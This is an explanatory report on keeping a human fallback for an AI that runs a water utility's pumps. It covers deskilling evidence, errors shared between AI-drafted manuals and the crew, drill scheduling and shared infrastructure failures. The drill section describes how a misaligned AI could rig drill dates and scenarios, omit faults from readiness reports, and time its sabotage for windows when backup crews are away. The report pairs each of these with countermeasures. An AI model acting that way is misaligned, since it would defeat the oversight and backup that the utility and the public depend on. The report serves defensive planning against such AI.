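The experiment covered one task and one company's models. Every model was given the faulty code, so the experiment didn't measure how much better the models would have done without it. Still, the results show that asking a model to work independently, even with the right reference material attached, may produce little more than a rewording of the original.

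People have a similar problem called **automation bias**, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion instead of looking for themselves. Psychologists distinguish errors of omission, in which people overlook a problem because the machine didn't flag it, from errors of commission, in which they follow a wrong suggestion. A reviewer of the pump manual could make both kinds of error by overlooking the missing chapter and approving the wrong pressure limit.

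People find it hard to check something once they have an answer in mind, even when no machine suggested it. After the first correction to the satellite count, one of Rovai's tables showed 44 exploded or collided objects that the other catalogue still listed as in orbit. Nearly all of them were due to the second error, but Rovai "saw confirmation". Yanada and colleagues think the workers in the Japanese reactor incident probably applied their mental picture of the first set of equipment to the second, and assumed that the same actions would work.

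A reviewer who writes an outline before opening the AI's draft is a stronger check, because someone who reads the draft first is more likely to ask only whether each page seems right. The outline can be a one-page list of what the crew must be able to do without the AI: recognise that it has failed, find out who may switch it off, read the reservoir levels, decide which stations to start first, and reach each other by telephone. The reviewer then ticks off each item found in the draft and can see which are missing. The planner in the "trust but verify" arrangement could do the same in perhaps an hour.

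An outline won't reveal a wrong pressure, and it can be no better than its author's knowledge of the plant, which is a problem if the author learned about the plant from the AI's training course. The utility could plant errors to test how much the order of work matters in its own case.

### Better on average, wrong everywhere

It is fairer to compare an AI-written manual with the plan an office would otherwise have than with an ideal one. Emergency managers told Aspen Digital that planning was among their heaviest burdens. Small offices lacked the time to write the plans they needed, while one city had more than 100 plans to track. One participant complained about flipping through 120 pages during an incident. Another described a capability that only people from "two or three cycles of preparedness ago" really understood. Jensen and colleagues report that many smaller offices have one full-time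 employee or none. For such an office, the realistic alternative to an AI draft may be a plan borrowed from a neighboring county ten years ago.

Human authors spread errors too. People wrote the faulty satellite software, and the feedwater case dates from decades before language models. An office that copies a template also copies its mistakes. If AI can produce a current, readable manual for a place that would otherwise have none, the crew will very likely be better off with it.

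An AI that does better on average can still raise the risk of disaster. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that local engineers write a separate manual for each of the twenty stations, and each manual independently has a 10% chance of containing a serious error. The AI writes one manual for all twenty, with a 4% chance of a serious error. On average, the engineers leave two stations with a bad manual and the AI leaves 0.8. But if the city can cope with the loss of at most five stations, the AI's manual is riskier, because it would disable all twenty 4% of the time, while the engineers' manuals would disable six or more only about 1.1% of the time. To match the engineers, the AI would have to cut its chance of a serious error to about 1.1%.

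The comparison depends heavily on the engineers working separately. If they had all copied one template with a 10% chance of a serious error, the AI's manual would be better on both measures. A planner should therefore find out how the old manuals were written before worrying about the risks of the AI's uniformity. It is also uncertain whether AI drafts are better on average. Jensen and colleagues write that nobody yet knows how well language models suit emergency management tasks.

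Errors shared across stations' manuals are easier to fix than separate ones, provided they appear at one station at a time. If a burst main reveals a bad page at one station, the utility can correct it at all twenty within days, whereas twenty separately written manuals would each need their own inspection. But when the AI itself fails, crews at every station need the manual on the same day, so the utility can't use one station's experience to correct the others in time. People should therefore write the pages on running without the AI themselves, working from the equipment and not from the AI's records, even if the AI drafts everything else.

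## Can staff who learned with AI work without it?

A correct manual only helps if staff can follow it. At the water utility, the AI has run the pumps for years and designed the crew's training course. Operators who once ran the pumps themselves may have lost the skill through disuse. Newer staff may never have learned it, because they always had the AI's help. Anyone the AI taught may also have picked up its mistakes.

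People often use "deskilling" to cover lost skills, skills never learned, and errors learned from the AI, but these affect independence differently. Lost skills and skills never learned make the crew worse on any call-out, whatever caused the AI to fail, so they raise q, the crew's own chance of failing in the joint-failure formula. Errors learned from the AI raise c, the shared fraction, because they make the crew fail in the same situations as the AI. Practice can restore a lost skill, but practising from a faulty manual only reinforces the manual's errors.

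Staff sometimes perform worse without AI only because they are missing a useful tool. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González et al., 2026) points out that worse performance without a tool doesn't show that using it harmed anyone. To show harm, researchers have to compare AI users' performance with their own earlier performance or with that of people who never used the AI.

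### Skills lost through disuse

The idea that people can lose, through disuse, the manual and mental skills they need when automation fails goes back to Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues cite for this point.

The most direct evidence about AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for growths that could become cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool in late 2021 to mark suspicious tissue on the doctor's screen. The centres switched the tool on or off according to the date, so the doctors still did many examinations unaided. The study compared unaided examinations from roughly the three months before the tool arrived with those from the three months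 after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma (a precancerous growth) or cancer in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 examinations done without the AI. The fall was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and adjusting for the patients' age and sex barely changed the result.

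The study was not a randomised comparison. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. The centres did 1,382 examinations, with and without AI, in the second period, compared with 795 in the first. Busier doctors seeing a different mix of patients might have found fewer growths even if AI had not been introduced. The centres with the highest detection rates beforehand also had the largest falls, which could partly reflect unusually high rates in the first period. The doctors found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before.

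Disuse is also a doubtful explanation for the fall. The doctors had built their skill over decades and still used it on days without AI, so it is unlikely to have faded in three months. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had become less motivated, focused and responsible when they worked without AI. A lapse of attention is bad for patients, but people can probably recover from it faster than from the loss of a skill.

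A Norwegian trial somewhat supports this reading. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations. The doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 29.7% of examinations before they had AI, 31.5% while they used it and 30.0% after they stopped. The rate before AI did not differ significantly from the rate afterward for either experienced or inexperienced doctors. Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so the Polish decline might be temporary.

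The Norwegian trial can't rule out a modest loss. For the experienced doctors, the 95% confidence interval for the change in the odds of finding a polyp runs from 24% lower to 12% higher. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 examinations or fewer in the final period. Still, *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians in only one study, the Polish one. Pedersen and colleagues also cite work by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection rates did not fall over three years, although the doctors may have improved with experience.

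The Polish figures also show how a fallback's decline can make the AI look better than it is. Before they had any AI, the doctors found growths in 28.4% of examinations. After the tool arrived, the same doctors found them in 25.3% of examinations with AI (a drop small enough to be chance) and 22.4% without it. Comparing only the two later rates leaves out the doctors' earlier performance. A utility that compares its AI with today's crew could likewise credit the AI with an advantage that comes partly from the crew's decline.

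### Skills never learned

Staff who joined after the AI took over have no old skill to lose. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested what happens when students practise with AI from the start in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025). Some high-school mathematics classes practised with GPT Base, an ordinary chatbot built on GPT-4. Others used GPT Tutor, which had guardrails that made it give hints instead of answers, and a control group had no AI. All the students then took an exam without AI, on problems similar to those they had practised.

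Students with the ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than the control group but scored 17% worse on the exam, according to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*. Those whose chatbot had guardrails solved 127% more and did no better or worse than the control group on the exam. Bastani and colleagues concluded that students without guardrails had used the chatbot as a "crutch".

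The 17% loss was no longer statistically significant (p was about 0.11) when Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed the data with corrections for the small number of classrooms (44). On the scale KQED used, the corrected 95% interval runs from a loss of roughly 39% to a gain of roughly 5%. The practice gains remained significant after the correction. It is therefore plausible but unproven that the ordinary chatbot harmed learning, but the students' marks with AI were clearly a poor guide to their marks without it. The exam came only minutes after the practice, so it didn't measure what the students would remember months later.

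*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports randomised experiments with a newer model. In one, 349 people did eleven fraction problems with a GPT-5 assistant in a sidebar and then three without it, while 318 others did all fourteen without AI. Losing a sidebar might itself be distracting, so the second group also had one, which showed worked solutions they had already seen and disappeared at the same point. The paper reports that people who had used the AI did worse on their own afterwards and were less persistent, which would matter a good deal to a crew dealing with a stuck valve without AI.

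Practising with AI can also improve what people do without it. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues describe an experiment by Lira and colleagues in which people wrote better unaided after practising with AI. In another experiment, Corbett and Tangen recruited 375 people who held firm misconceptions about psychology. At first, a personalised conversation with an AI corrected these misconceptions better than a textbook passage did. Two months later, both the conversation and textbook groups still held them less strongly than people who had chatted with an AI about something neutral.

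An AI tutor could therefore help the pump crew, particularly if it makes them work out the answer before it gives one. A simulator might be better still, since it would let them practise handling a burst main safely. But it has to behave like the real plant. If its builders copy the valve settings from the AI's records, the crew will memorize any wrong ones.

### Errors learned from the AI

Two psychologists at Deusto University, Vicente and Matute, ran the early experiments on inherited errors. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), they asked volunteers to diagnose an invented disease from pictures of tissue containing dark and light cells. A majority of dark cells meant that the patient was ill for half the volunteers, and a majority of light cells meant this for the rest. Some volunteers also saw recommendations from a simulated AI, which was right about 50 of the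 60 pictures and wrong about the other ten, in which 40% of the cells were dark and 60% light.

In an experiment with 199 people, those with the AI misclassified 35% of these ten pictures, while those working alone misclassified 6%. When everyone then worked without the AI, the people who had used it still misclassified 18% of such pictures, compared with 5% for the rest. In a further experiment, the error rate was 37% with the AI and 33% after it was removed, a difference that was not statistically significant. All of these people knew the correct rule and had passed a short test on it.

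Noticing the AI's mistakes did not prevent this. In the further experiment, about 81% of participants said they had spotted errors in its advice. Working alone first didn't protect people from bad advice either. One group that began without the AI misclassified 7% of the difficult pictures at first, then 37% once the AI started making recommendations. Veteran operators at the utility may therefore be more susceptible to bad advice than they expect if they start consulting the AI's successor on a tablet.

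Later experiments produced the same effect. Vicente, Matute and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning*, ran a similar test in medical training. According to Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, trainees who had used the AI later got 26% of its problem cases wrong when working without it, against 1% in the control group. They also chose the answer that fitted the AI's bias for 76% of new pictures with equal numbers of dark and light cells, against 39% in the control group. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, repeated the experiment with 243 people recruited online, including a control group that never saw the AI. They also tested whether it helps to tell people beforehand that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes.

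The joint-failure formula can convert these results into a shared fraction, c. If q is the never-assisted group's error rate on the AI's problem cases, c is the value at which the formula gives the higher error rate found among people who had used the AI.

| Experiment | Errors by people not yet exposed to the AI | Errors after the AI had gone | Implied shared fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicente and Matute, 2023, second experiment | 5% | 18% | 0.14 |
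| Vicente and Matute, 2023, third experiment | 7% | 33% | 0.28 |
| Vicente and colleagues, 2025 | 1% | 26% | 0.25 |
| Vicente and Matute, 2026, third experiment, no warning | 6% | 24% | 0.19 |
| Vicente and Matute, 2026, third experiment, with warning | 6% | 15% | 0.10 |

Even the lowest of these values would almost triple the chance of a joint failure in the earlier invented case, where the crew's own failure rate was 5%. The values count only the errors that people picked up from the AI, which would add to any tendency for people and the AI to find the same cases hard. They are not estimates for a pump crew, because the volunteers in the 2026 experiment spent about thirteen minutes on a made-up disease and nothing depended on their answers.

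The warning is easy to give and probably worthwhile, but it is a weak defence. In the experiment shown in the table, it made almost no difference while the AI was giving advice, and the later gap between warned and unwarned people was not statistically significant. It worked better in an earlier experiment in the same series, where it roughly halved the errors people made after the AI's advice stopped.

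The evidence that people keep an AI's bias after they stop using it comes mostly from one group of researchers and one kind of task. A separate laboratory reported a related effect in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024). Participants judged whether the twelve faces in a picture looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half the pictures were more sad. Participants chose "more sad" 49.9% of the time before working with an AI and 56.3% of the time while working with one biased towards sadness, even though they answered before seeing the AI's response to each picture. By the last block of pictures, this had risen to 61.4%. The experiment only measured people who were still using the AI, so it shows that people can absorb a bias but not how long they keep it. Glickman and Sharot also found that an accurate AI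 improved people's judgement.

### From volunteers and clinicians to operators

None of these studies tested pilots or control-room staff. Fortune's (2025) coverage of the Polish study mentions earlier evidence from aviation of professionals relying too much on automation at the expense of safety. But relying too much on a running system is a different problem from being unable to work once it stops.

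The colonoscopy results probably understate how much skill a pump crew could lose. The Polish doctors examined patients without AI every week, while the crew may not touch a pump for months. The Norwegian doctors also had time to readjust, since most did at least 80 examinations after giving up the AI, whereas a crew called to a burst main would have only hours.

Students are a reasonable model for a new recruit but a poor one for an operator who ran the pumps by hand for ten years. That operator also knows things that the volunteers in the tissue experiments didn't, such as how a pump sounds when it is about to trip. Routine operation also exposes some errors. If the AI has taught the crew a wrong setting for a valve they use every week, somebody will notice when the pressure drops. But errors about the valves they use only in emergencies, which matter most for the fallback, can last for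 years.

Even experts who can see the results of their decisions may fail to correct an AI's error. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026), practising physicians worked with an AI that wrongly classified some patients as especially responsive to a treatment. The doctors then saw which patients recovered, and these results showed that the classification was useless. They still gave the treatment more often to the patients labelled responsive and judged it more effective for them, even in an experiment where it had no effect on anyone.

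Telling learners after every case whether they and the AI were right might work better, but the evidence is mixed. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which Cabitza and Vicente gave medical students different kinds of AI support. When students later worked without help, those who had received this feedback got 56% of the cases that depended on a hidden rule right, compared with 48% for those who had received only the AI's advice. On cases that followed the known rules, the feedback group did slightly worse, at 74% compared with 78%. Every hidden-rule case required a positive diagnosis, so the feedback may only have made students more willing to give one.

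### Measuring what a crew can do unaided

The utility's records list twelve certified staff as its fallback. These records show only how many people could turn up and that each once passed a test, perhaps with the AI's help. If the AI wrote the answer key, a trainee could earn full marks by repeating its mistakes.

An honest exam could miss inherited errors too, because they affect so few of the questions. In the 2026 experiment by Vicente and Matute, people who had used the AI without a warning later classified about 91% of the unambiguous pictures correctly on their own, compared with about 94% for people who had never used it. Both groups would pass at any ordinary pass mark, although the first group made four times as many errors on the pictures that the AI got wrong. The utility should therefore report the crew's error rate on the AI's known weak spots separately from the overall rate.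 The questions that test those weak spots should come from the AI's past failures and from inspecting the equipment.

Asking staff whether they feel ready to work without AI won't reliably show whether they can. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues cite work by Fernandes and colleagues in which AI help improved people's logical reasoning but left them poor judges of how well they had done.

Speed matters as much as accuracy, because the reservoirs hold only about a day's supply. Suppose, for illustration, that the crew works in six pairs and a practised pair needs two hours to reach a station and take it over. The pairs would cover all twenty stations in four rounds, or eight hours. If they are out of practice and need five hours per station, they would take twenty hours, and a single locked gate could use up most of the roughly four hours left. An exercise at one station, with the van already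 parked outside, would not reveal the difference.

The crew must also be able to run the stations for as long as the AI is down. In a week-long outage, the twelve have to split into two shifts of six. Each person then looks after more than three stations, and their usual jobs go undone. Even a crew that makes no mistakes may not be able to supply as much water as the AI did, just as air traffic controllers handle fewer flights when they go back to manual methods. The classroom and laboratory tests lasted minutes, so they can't show how error rates change by the third night. Occupational Health & Safety's *The Hidden Safety Risk of AI*, a 2026 opinion article, suggests that leaders ask what their organisation could still do after thirty days without its AI safety systems. The article offers no data, but few organisations could answer that question from their training records.

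A disconnection drill that runs over several shifts would let the utility measure speed, errors and endurance together. The crew could also do similar tasks with and without the AI, a comparison that Anderson and Zaza propose, according to Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues. The difference would show how much the crew depends on the AI today, but not whether their skills have declined. To measure decline, the utility needs a record from before the AI took over, like the one the Polish centres had. Without one, it could ask a neighbouring utility that still runs its pumps by hand to have its own operators do the same tasks.

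## What if AI schedules the drills and reports readiness?

At the utility, the AI chooses the dates of the crew's drills, writes the scenarios and compiles the results for managers.

Drills expose latent faults, such as a seized valve, while there is still time to fix them. They also keep the crew in practice and show managers how ready the fallback is, which affects how much managers rely on it and spend on it. The table gives invented examples of how the AI could undermine each of these three functions.

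| What the AI does | Finding latent faults | Keeping skills alive | Telling managers how ready the crew is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the dates | Drills fall on mild nights, when no pump works hard enough to show a fault | The same four people are always on shift | Scores describe the crew on its easiest days |
| Writes the scenarios | No drill uses the valves that the AI's records have wrong | The crew rehearses burst mains but never the loss of the AI | A pass covers only the problems that the AI expected |
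| Compiles the results | The summary leaves out a note about a stiff valve | Nobody learns which tasks need more practice | A cancelled drill counts as a pass |

An AI can schedule unrepresentative drills without bad intent. If told to minimise disruption, it will choose quiet nights, and most managers would approve. A misaligned AI could choose the same nights for another reason, and managers couldn't tell the difference from the calendar. It could also steer every drill away from a valve it knew was faulty.

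Scheduling an outage for a quiet time can hide weaknesses in the backup. *Strategy for scheduled downtime of hospital information system utilizing third-party applications* describes how a large hospital shut down its information system for about 90 minutes from 2 a.m., after warning every department. The hospital had 1,936 inpatients at the time, but staff issued only 22 prescriptions through the backup system. The hour was sensible for an upgrade, but the outage gives little idea of how the backup would cope on a weekday morning.

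### Spreading the drills out

Nuclear plants use **staggered testing**, in which staff test similar components at evenly spaced times instead of all together. According to the NRC guide NUREG/CR-5485, a technician who makes a slip on one pump is less likely to repeat it on the next if weeks separate the two jobs, and a fault that affects several components has less time to stay hidden because a test of any one of them may reveal it. *Time Dependent Analysis with Common Cause Failure Events in RiskSpectrum* (Krcal and Bäckström, 2014) describes the usual procedure, in which staff test the whole group at once if a component fails and otherwise wait until the next one is due.

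If the pump crew drills at all twenty stations in a single week each year, a fault that appears everywhere at a random moment will stay hidden for about six months on average. Drilling at one station every two and a half weeks or so cuts that average to about nine days. This twentyfold improvement is the largest possible from staggering drills across twenty stations. In Krcal and Bäckström's analysis, staggering the drills makes a shared failure of k components up to k times less likely at any given moment.

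The full benefit of staggering depends on what Krcal and Bäckström call the "perfect testing assumption", that a component's success in a test rules out every shared failure involving it. Drills often don't meet this assumption. If the AI's manual gives the wrong pressure limit and the examiner marks the crew against the manual, all twenty stations will pass whatever the schedule. According to NUREG/CR-5485, staggering is unlikely to catch errors in the procedure itself.

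### Striking in an uncovered window

Evenly spaced dates are also easy to predict, which matters if the AI might choose when to fail. Suppose, for illustration, that leave, retraining and pump maintenance make the crew unavailable 5% of the time, or about 18 days a year. A random AI breakdown would have a 5% chance of happening while the crew is unavailable. An AI that knows the calendar could always wait until then to fail.

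Shortening the windows helps much more against accidents than against such an agent. If the utility cut the crew's unavailability to 1%, an accidental breakdown would have only a 1% chance of happening while the crew was unavailable, but the agent would still have three or four days a year to choose from.

A second fallback helps only if it is available when the first is not. Suppose the utility hires a contractor whose crew is also unavailable 5% of the time. If the two crews' absences are unrelated, both are away 0.25% of the time, or about 22 hours a year. But a scheduler that puts both absences in the same eighteen days raises the overlap to 5%, and the contractor is then never available when the utility's own crew is away. Each crew's attendance record would look the same as before, so a manager would notice the change only by comparing the two crews' calendars.

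An honest scheduler can do better than chance by never scheduling the crews to be away together, which is a good reason to let software plan the calendar. It can also do worse by accident. For example, an AI told to arrange retraining for the weeks of lowest water demand might send both crews away during the same two weeks of February. Requiring at least one crew to be available at all times protects against both this mistake and sabotage. A person with a printed calendar can enforce this rule without knowing why the AI chose any date.

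Hiding the calendar from the AI gives less protection than the arithmetic suggests. An agent that can't tell when a window is open has to strike blindly and is back to a 5% chance, but an AI that runs the pumps will notice when somebody takes one out of service. Keeping future dates secret makes it harder for the AI to prepare a strike in advance, but the AI can still use a window that it can see.

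### Does surprise make a difference?

Much of the evidence on surprise comes from inspections. Chile bans the sale of hake, a threatened fish, every September. Gonzalez Lira and Mobarak (2018), in *Enforcing Regulation under Illicit Adaptation*, worked with the national fisheries service to vary how often and how predictably inspectors visited street markets. They also sent in mystery shoppers to find out what vendors were selling. Vendors who could predict the visits hid their hake, or kept it on ice and claimed to have bought it in August. Unpredictable visits reduced actual sales much more than predictable ones. Visiting more often backfired because vendors learned the inspectors' routine faster. A utility that responds to doubts about its AI by adding drills on a regular pattern could make the same mistake.

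American nursing homes react in a similar way to inspections that are officially unannounced but follow a rough timetable. *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections* (Gandhi, Olenski and Shi, 2025) found that homes slackened after an inspection and worked harder as the next one approached, and that patients' survival followed the same pattern. The paper estimates that unpredictable timing would produce as much extra effort as 12% more inspections (10% in a revised version), which is a useful gain but not a huge one. Predictable inspections still have some value. *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality* (Chen and Dillender, 2025) found that nearly all the improvements vanished once inspectors had left, yet patients admitted to higher-rated homes were still less likely to die. An announced drill might likewise show which stations are weakest while making all of them look better than they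 are.

*Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys* (Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues, 2017), a Danish trial, found no benefit from surprise inspections. All 23 public hospitals in the trial had a date for an inspection, but surveyors arrived about three months early at twelve of them, chosen at random. They rated standards as consistently met in 95.9% of checks at these hospitals and 96.4% at the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the hospitals knew that the results would stay private and would not affect their accreditation, so those expecting a visit had little reason to prepare. Surprise probably matters most when the party under test has something to gain by looking good, as Chilean fish vendors did and a misaligned AI would.

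Surprise exercises can find problems. In the first half of 2026, actors posing as patients with bird flu symptoms walked into hospitals and clinics in New York, New Jersey and the U.S. Virgin Islands. Kyaw, Foote and colleagues (2026), in *Unannounced Drills Using Patient Actors to Evaluate Health Care Facility Readiness*, report that staff both masked and isolated the patient in 44 of 73 drills, or 60%. The clinician wore all the recommended protective equipment in only 25% of the drills that reached a clinician.

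Much of what these drills found depended on the choice of scenario. The actors played patients who had handled a sick duck in Central Park but had not travelled. Staff asked arriving patients about travel in 80% of drills and about exposures specific to bird flu in about 10%. A scenario about a returning traveller would have missed this weakness. Kyaw and colleagues had no announced drills for comparison, so they couldn't measure how much surprise affected the results. Some staff may also have known that a drill was coming, and coordinators received a leaflet on bird flu beforehand, so true readiness could be lower than the drills suggest.

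### When hospitals lost their electronic records

Unplanned computer failures test a fallback without anyone choosing the date. When a London critical care unit lost its records system, staff moved prescriptions onto paper. Mehta, Sloss and colleagues (2019, *39th International Symposium on Intensive Care and Emergency Medicine*) compared the paper charts of 47 patients with their electronic prescriptions and found 26 medication errors and one missing allergy. Pharmacists had double-checked charts to prevent such errors, but the timing of the failure kept them from doing so consistently.

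Other hospitals stayed open but worked more slowly or did less. *Effects of Electronic Health Record Implementation and Barriers to Adoption and Use*, a review, cites a comparison in which surgical patients affected by an outage spent 10% longer in the operating room and 4% longer in hospital afterwards. In *Emergency Department Workload and Crowding During a Major Electronic Health Record Breakdown*, staff workload rose substantially but the effect on crowding varied. After the cyberattack described in *When all computers shut down*, a hospital stopped all procedures that were not life-saving and sent some patients elsewhere. A readiness report that recorded only whether each hospital stayed open would have left out most of these effects.

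One hospital's account of an outage was probably too favourable. *What are the implications for patient safety and experience* describes an internal review of the hospital's incident reports, which concluded that the outage had caused no harm. Yet junior doctors described cases in which patients had been, or could have been, at risk. For example, staff did not always check whether an infection was resistant to the antibiotic the patient was taking. Staff working extra hours to keep a ward running may not stop to file incident reports. An honest AI that compiled the same reports would reach the same conclusion as the review.

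### Readiness reports that people falsified

In June 2003, guards at Y-12, an American nuclear weapons site that stores enriched uranium, took part in a mock attack. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004) reports that the test was supposed to provide realistic data for the site's security plan, but two members of the guard force saw computer simulations of all four attack scenarios shortly beforehand. POGO's *Cheating on Security Tests at Y-12 Is Nothing New* quotes the inspectors' findings that in earlier years guards had learned which building and wall the mock attackers would target and whether they would stage a diversion.

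Managers saw only the good results. The plant rated the guard contractor's work "outstanding" for the period that included the test and paid it $2.2 million in award fees, according to The Vindicator's *Probe finds guards cheated in nuke plant terrorism drills*. An executive of the contractor replied that the two were supervisors filling in for absent colleagues, who had reviewed the same plans two weeks earlier. (If so, more people knew the plans than the two who were caught.)

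The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General found the problem again after a real security breach at Y-12 in 2012. Guards had received a knowledge test, with its answers, before they took it. The Center for Public Integrity reported a similar case in the small unit that protects the Energy Secretary. Examiners gave the unit advance notice, coached it on the right answers and automatically passed it on sections it hadn't completed.

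People have done all this without AI, but the utility's AI could do it more easily, and even by accident. Because the AI writes both the drill scenarios and the training course, it might schedule a refresher on burst mains the week before a burst-main drill. The crew would score well but be no better at anything else. An observer should therefore write down the times and failures on paper, and managers should see those sheets as well as the AI's summary. Cancelled drills and unfinished steps should have their own column.

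### The case for random dates

The theory of **inspection games** explains why inspectors should be unpredictable. In the simplest version, an inspector decides whether to inspect and another player decides whether to break the rules. In an example from *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013), a player who breaks the rules gains 2 if nobody inspects and loses 1 if somebody does. Suppose obeying is worth 0 and the inspector inspects with probability p. Breaking the rules is then worth 2(1 − p) − p, or 2 − 3p, which is negative once p exceeds two-thirds. If inspections cost money, neither side can settle on a fixed choice, because an inspector who always inspects wastes money on someone who obeys, while one who never inspects gives the other player a reason to break the rules.

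*Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) generalises Dresher's inspection game, in which an inspector spreads a few visits over many periods and the other player can count them. While the inspector has some visits left, but fewer than the number of periods left, both players choose at random in each period. The inspector does better by committing to a random plan in advance. The utility can therefore tell everyone, including the AI, how likely a drill is in any week, and needs to keep only the actual dates secret.

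An AI that can count drills can exploit a fixed annual number of them. If the utility holds exactly four a year and the fourth takes place in September, the AI can predict that there will be no more until January. The utility could instead hold a drill each week with a probability of one in thirteen. This also averages four a year, but past drills would not help the AI predict the next one. However, random dates cluster, and any given half-year has about a one-in-eight chance of passing without a drill. The utility could fill long gaps with scheduled drills, provided that the random ones continue.

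These games are a better model of staff who might cut corners than of a misaligned AI. A penalty deters only someone who expects to suffer from it, and an AI planning a single decisive strike might not care what happens to it afterwards. Against such an AI, random drills are useful mainly for finding the sabotage before the strike, which requires the utility to randomize the scenarios as well as the dates.

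Choosing drill dates at random offers no protection if the AI manages the calendar, because it can read the dates in advance. *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring* (2026) separates disclosed from undisclosed dates in its simulated audits. In one condition, the auditor picks four of twelve rounds at random and discloses them. In another, the auditor discloses only the odds of an audit.

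The randomness must also come from outside the AI, since an AI that generates the dates has them in advance. Having a manager pick dates on a whim isn't ideal either, because people are bad at being random. *Randomization to Reduce Terror Threats at Large Venues* (2025) recommends automating random security checks instead of leaving the choice to individual guards. The utility could use a small computer with no network connection, or draw a playing card each week from a single suit and hold a drill if it's the ace. Whoever draws the card should keep the result on paper. Van bookings, overtime requests and changes to the leave roster could give the date away, so they have to stay off any system the AI reads.

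### The cost and danger of surprise

Surprise drills are expensive, and hospitals often cancel them. *Design of simulation-based medical education* reports cancellation rates of 28–67% for unannounced simulations on working wards, where a rush of patients or a shortage of staff can force a postponement. At those rates, a utility that wants four completed drills would have to plan six to twelve. Hospitals also need extra staff to care for real patients while colleagues take part.

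If managers postpone drills whenever the AI forecasts high demand, a mistaken or dishonest forecast can also delay any drill. Whoever decides whether to postpone a drill should check the reservoir gauges and the weather, and then draw a new date.

Some drills are dangerous. *Simulation in the clinical setting* warns that organisers could accidentally leave dummy medication on a ward. In *IN SITU*, a study of emergency departments, staff worried that unannounced simulations took them away from patients. Some felt that they learned more when they had notice and time to discuss the exercise afterwards. At the utility, people who suddenly take control of twenty stations in a heatwave could cause the emergency they are practising for by bursting a main.

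The evidence on learning is less clear than these complaints suggest. *GENESISS 2*, a review of simulations in working hospitals, cites a comparison between unannounced exercises and exercises with an hour's notice. Participants reported no significant difference in learning or stress. The review also found that organisers mostly used unannounced exercises to audit a system and announced ones to train people, and the utility needs both auditing and training.

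The drill date should be kept from the AI but not from the staff, because much of the danger comes from surprising them. A manager can tell the crew in person a few days ahead and ask them to keep the date out of their work calendars and messages. The crew can then prepare safely, and the AI has much less chance to arrange an easy day. Advance notice would spoil any measurement of how quickly people respond at three in the morning. To measure that, the utility can occasionally call the crew out without warning, time their arrival at the stations, and send them home before anyone touches a pump.

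## When do shared networks and suppliers disable the fallback too?

A pump crew with a correct manual and plenty of practice still needs telephones, electricity for the pumps and a way through the station doors. If the AI needs the same things, one fault can stop both. Official investigators have examined in detail several such failures in ordinary software and telephone networks. None of these failures involved AI, but an AI and its human fallback could easily share the same weak points.

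### One flight plan and two processors

On 28 August 2023, a public holiday, a single flight plan caused the software that processes flight plans for Britain's air traffic controllers to stop working. According to the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), the failure affected more than 700,000 people and probably cost £75 million to £100 million.

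For each flight, the airline files a plan that lists points along the route, called waypoints. Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic across Europe, adds more waypoints and sends the plan to the countries that need it. In Britain, a processor works out where the aircraft will enter and leave UK airspace and passes that part of the route to the controllers.

The plan that caused the trouble was a valid one for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The processor found the entry point, then looked for an exit point that also appeared in the airline's original plan. It rejected the first two candidates because Eurocontrol had added them. The third was Deauville in France, whose code is DVL. Deauville wasn't in the original plan either, but the processor found a match because the plan included Devil's Lake in North Dakota, which has the same code. The matched exit point therefore came before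 the entry point on the route. The processor treated this as corrupt data and, as designed, disconnected itself to protect the controllers.

A second processor took over immediately. It had its own power supply, data feed and equipment room, but ran the same software on identical hardware. It received the same plan, produced the same result and disconnected itself too. Both had stopped within about 20 seconds of the plan's arrival.

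The second processor protected well against a burnt-out circuit board but not against a software bug. In the joint-failure formula, the shared fraction c would be close to 0 for hardware faults and 1 for a plan that the software couldn't handle. A planner who uses one average value for c could miss a class of failures that the backup will never cover.

NATS, the company that runs the system, and Frequentis Comsoft, which made it, told the review panel that the backup was mainly there for hardware faults. NATS uses different software in the backups for its most safety-critical systems, such as radar, but said the main obstacle to doing this more widely was the cost of building and checking the software. It might have been enough, and cheaper, to stop the backup from receiving a plan that had just shut down the primary. Frequentis Comsoft agreed, with hindsight, that the design should have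 done this.

The system had processed more than 15 million flight plans without encountering this combination of waypoints and route, so the fault had not appeared. NATS had specified at the design stage that the software must handle duplicate codes, but the programmers left out that logic, and nobody noticed until the flight to Paris.

### Seven terminals for 800 plans an hour

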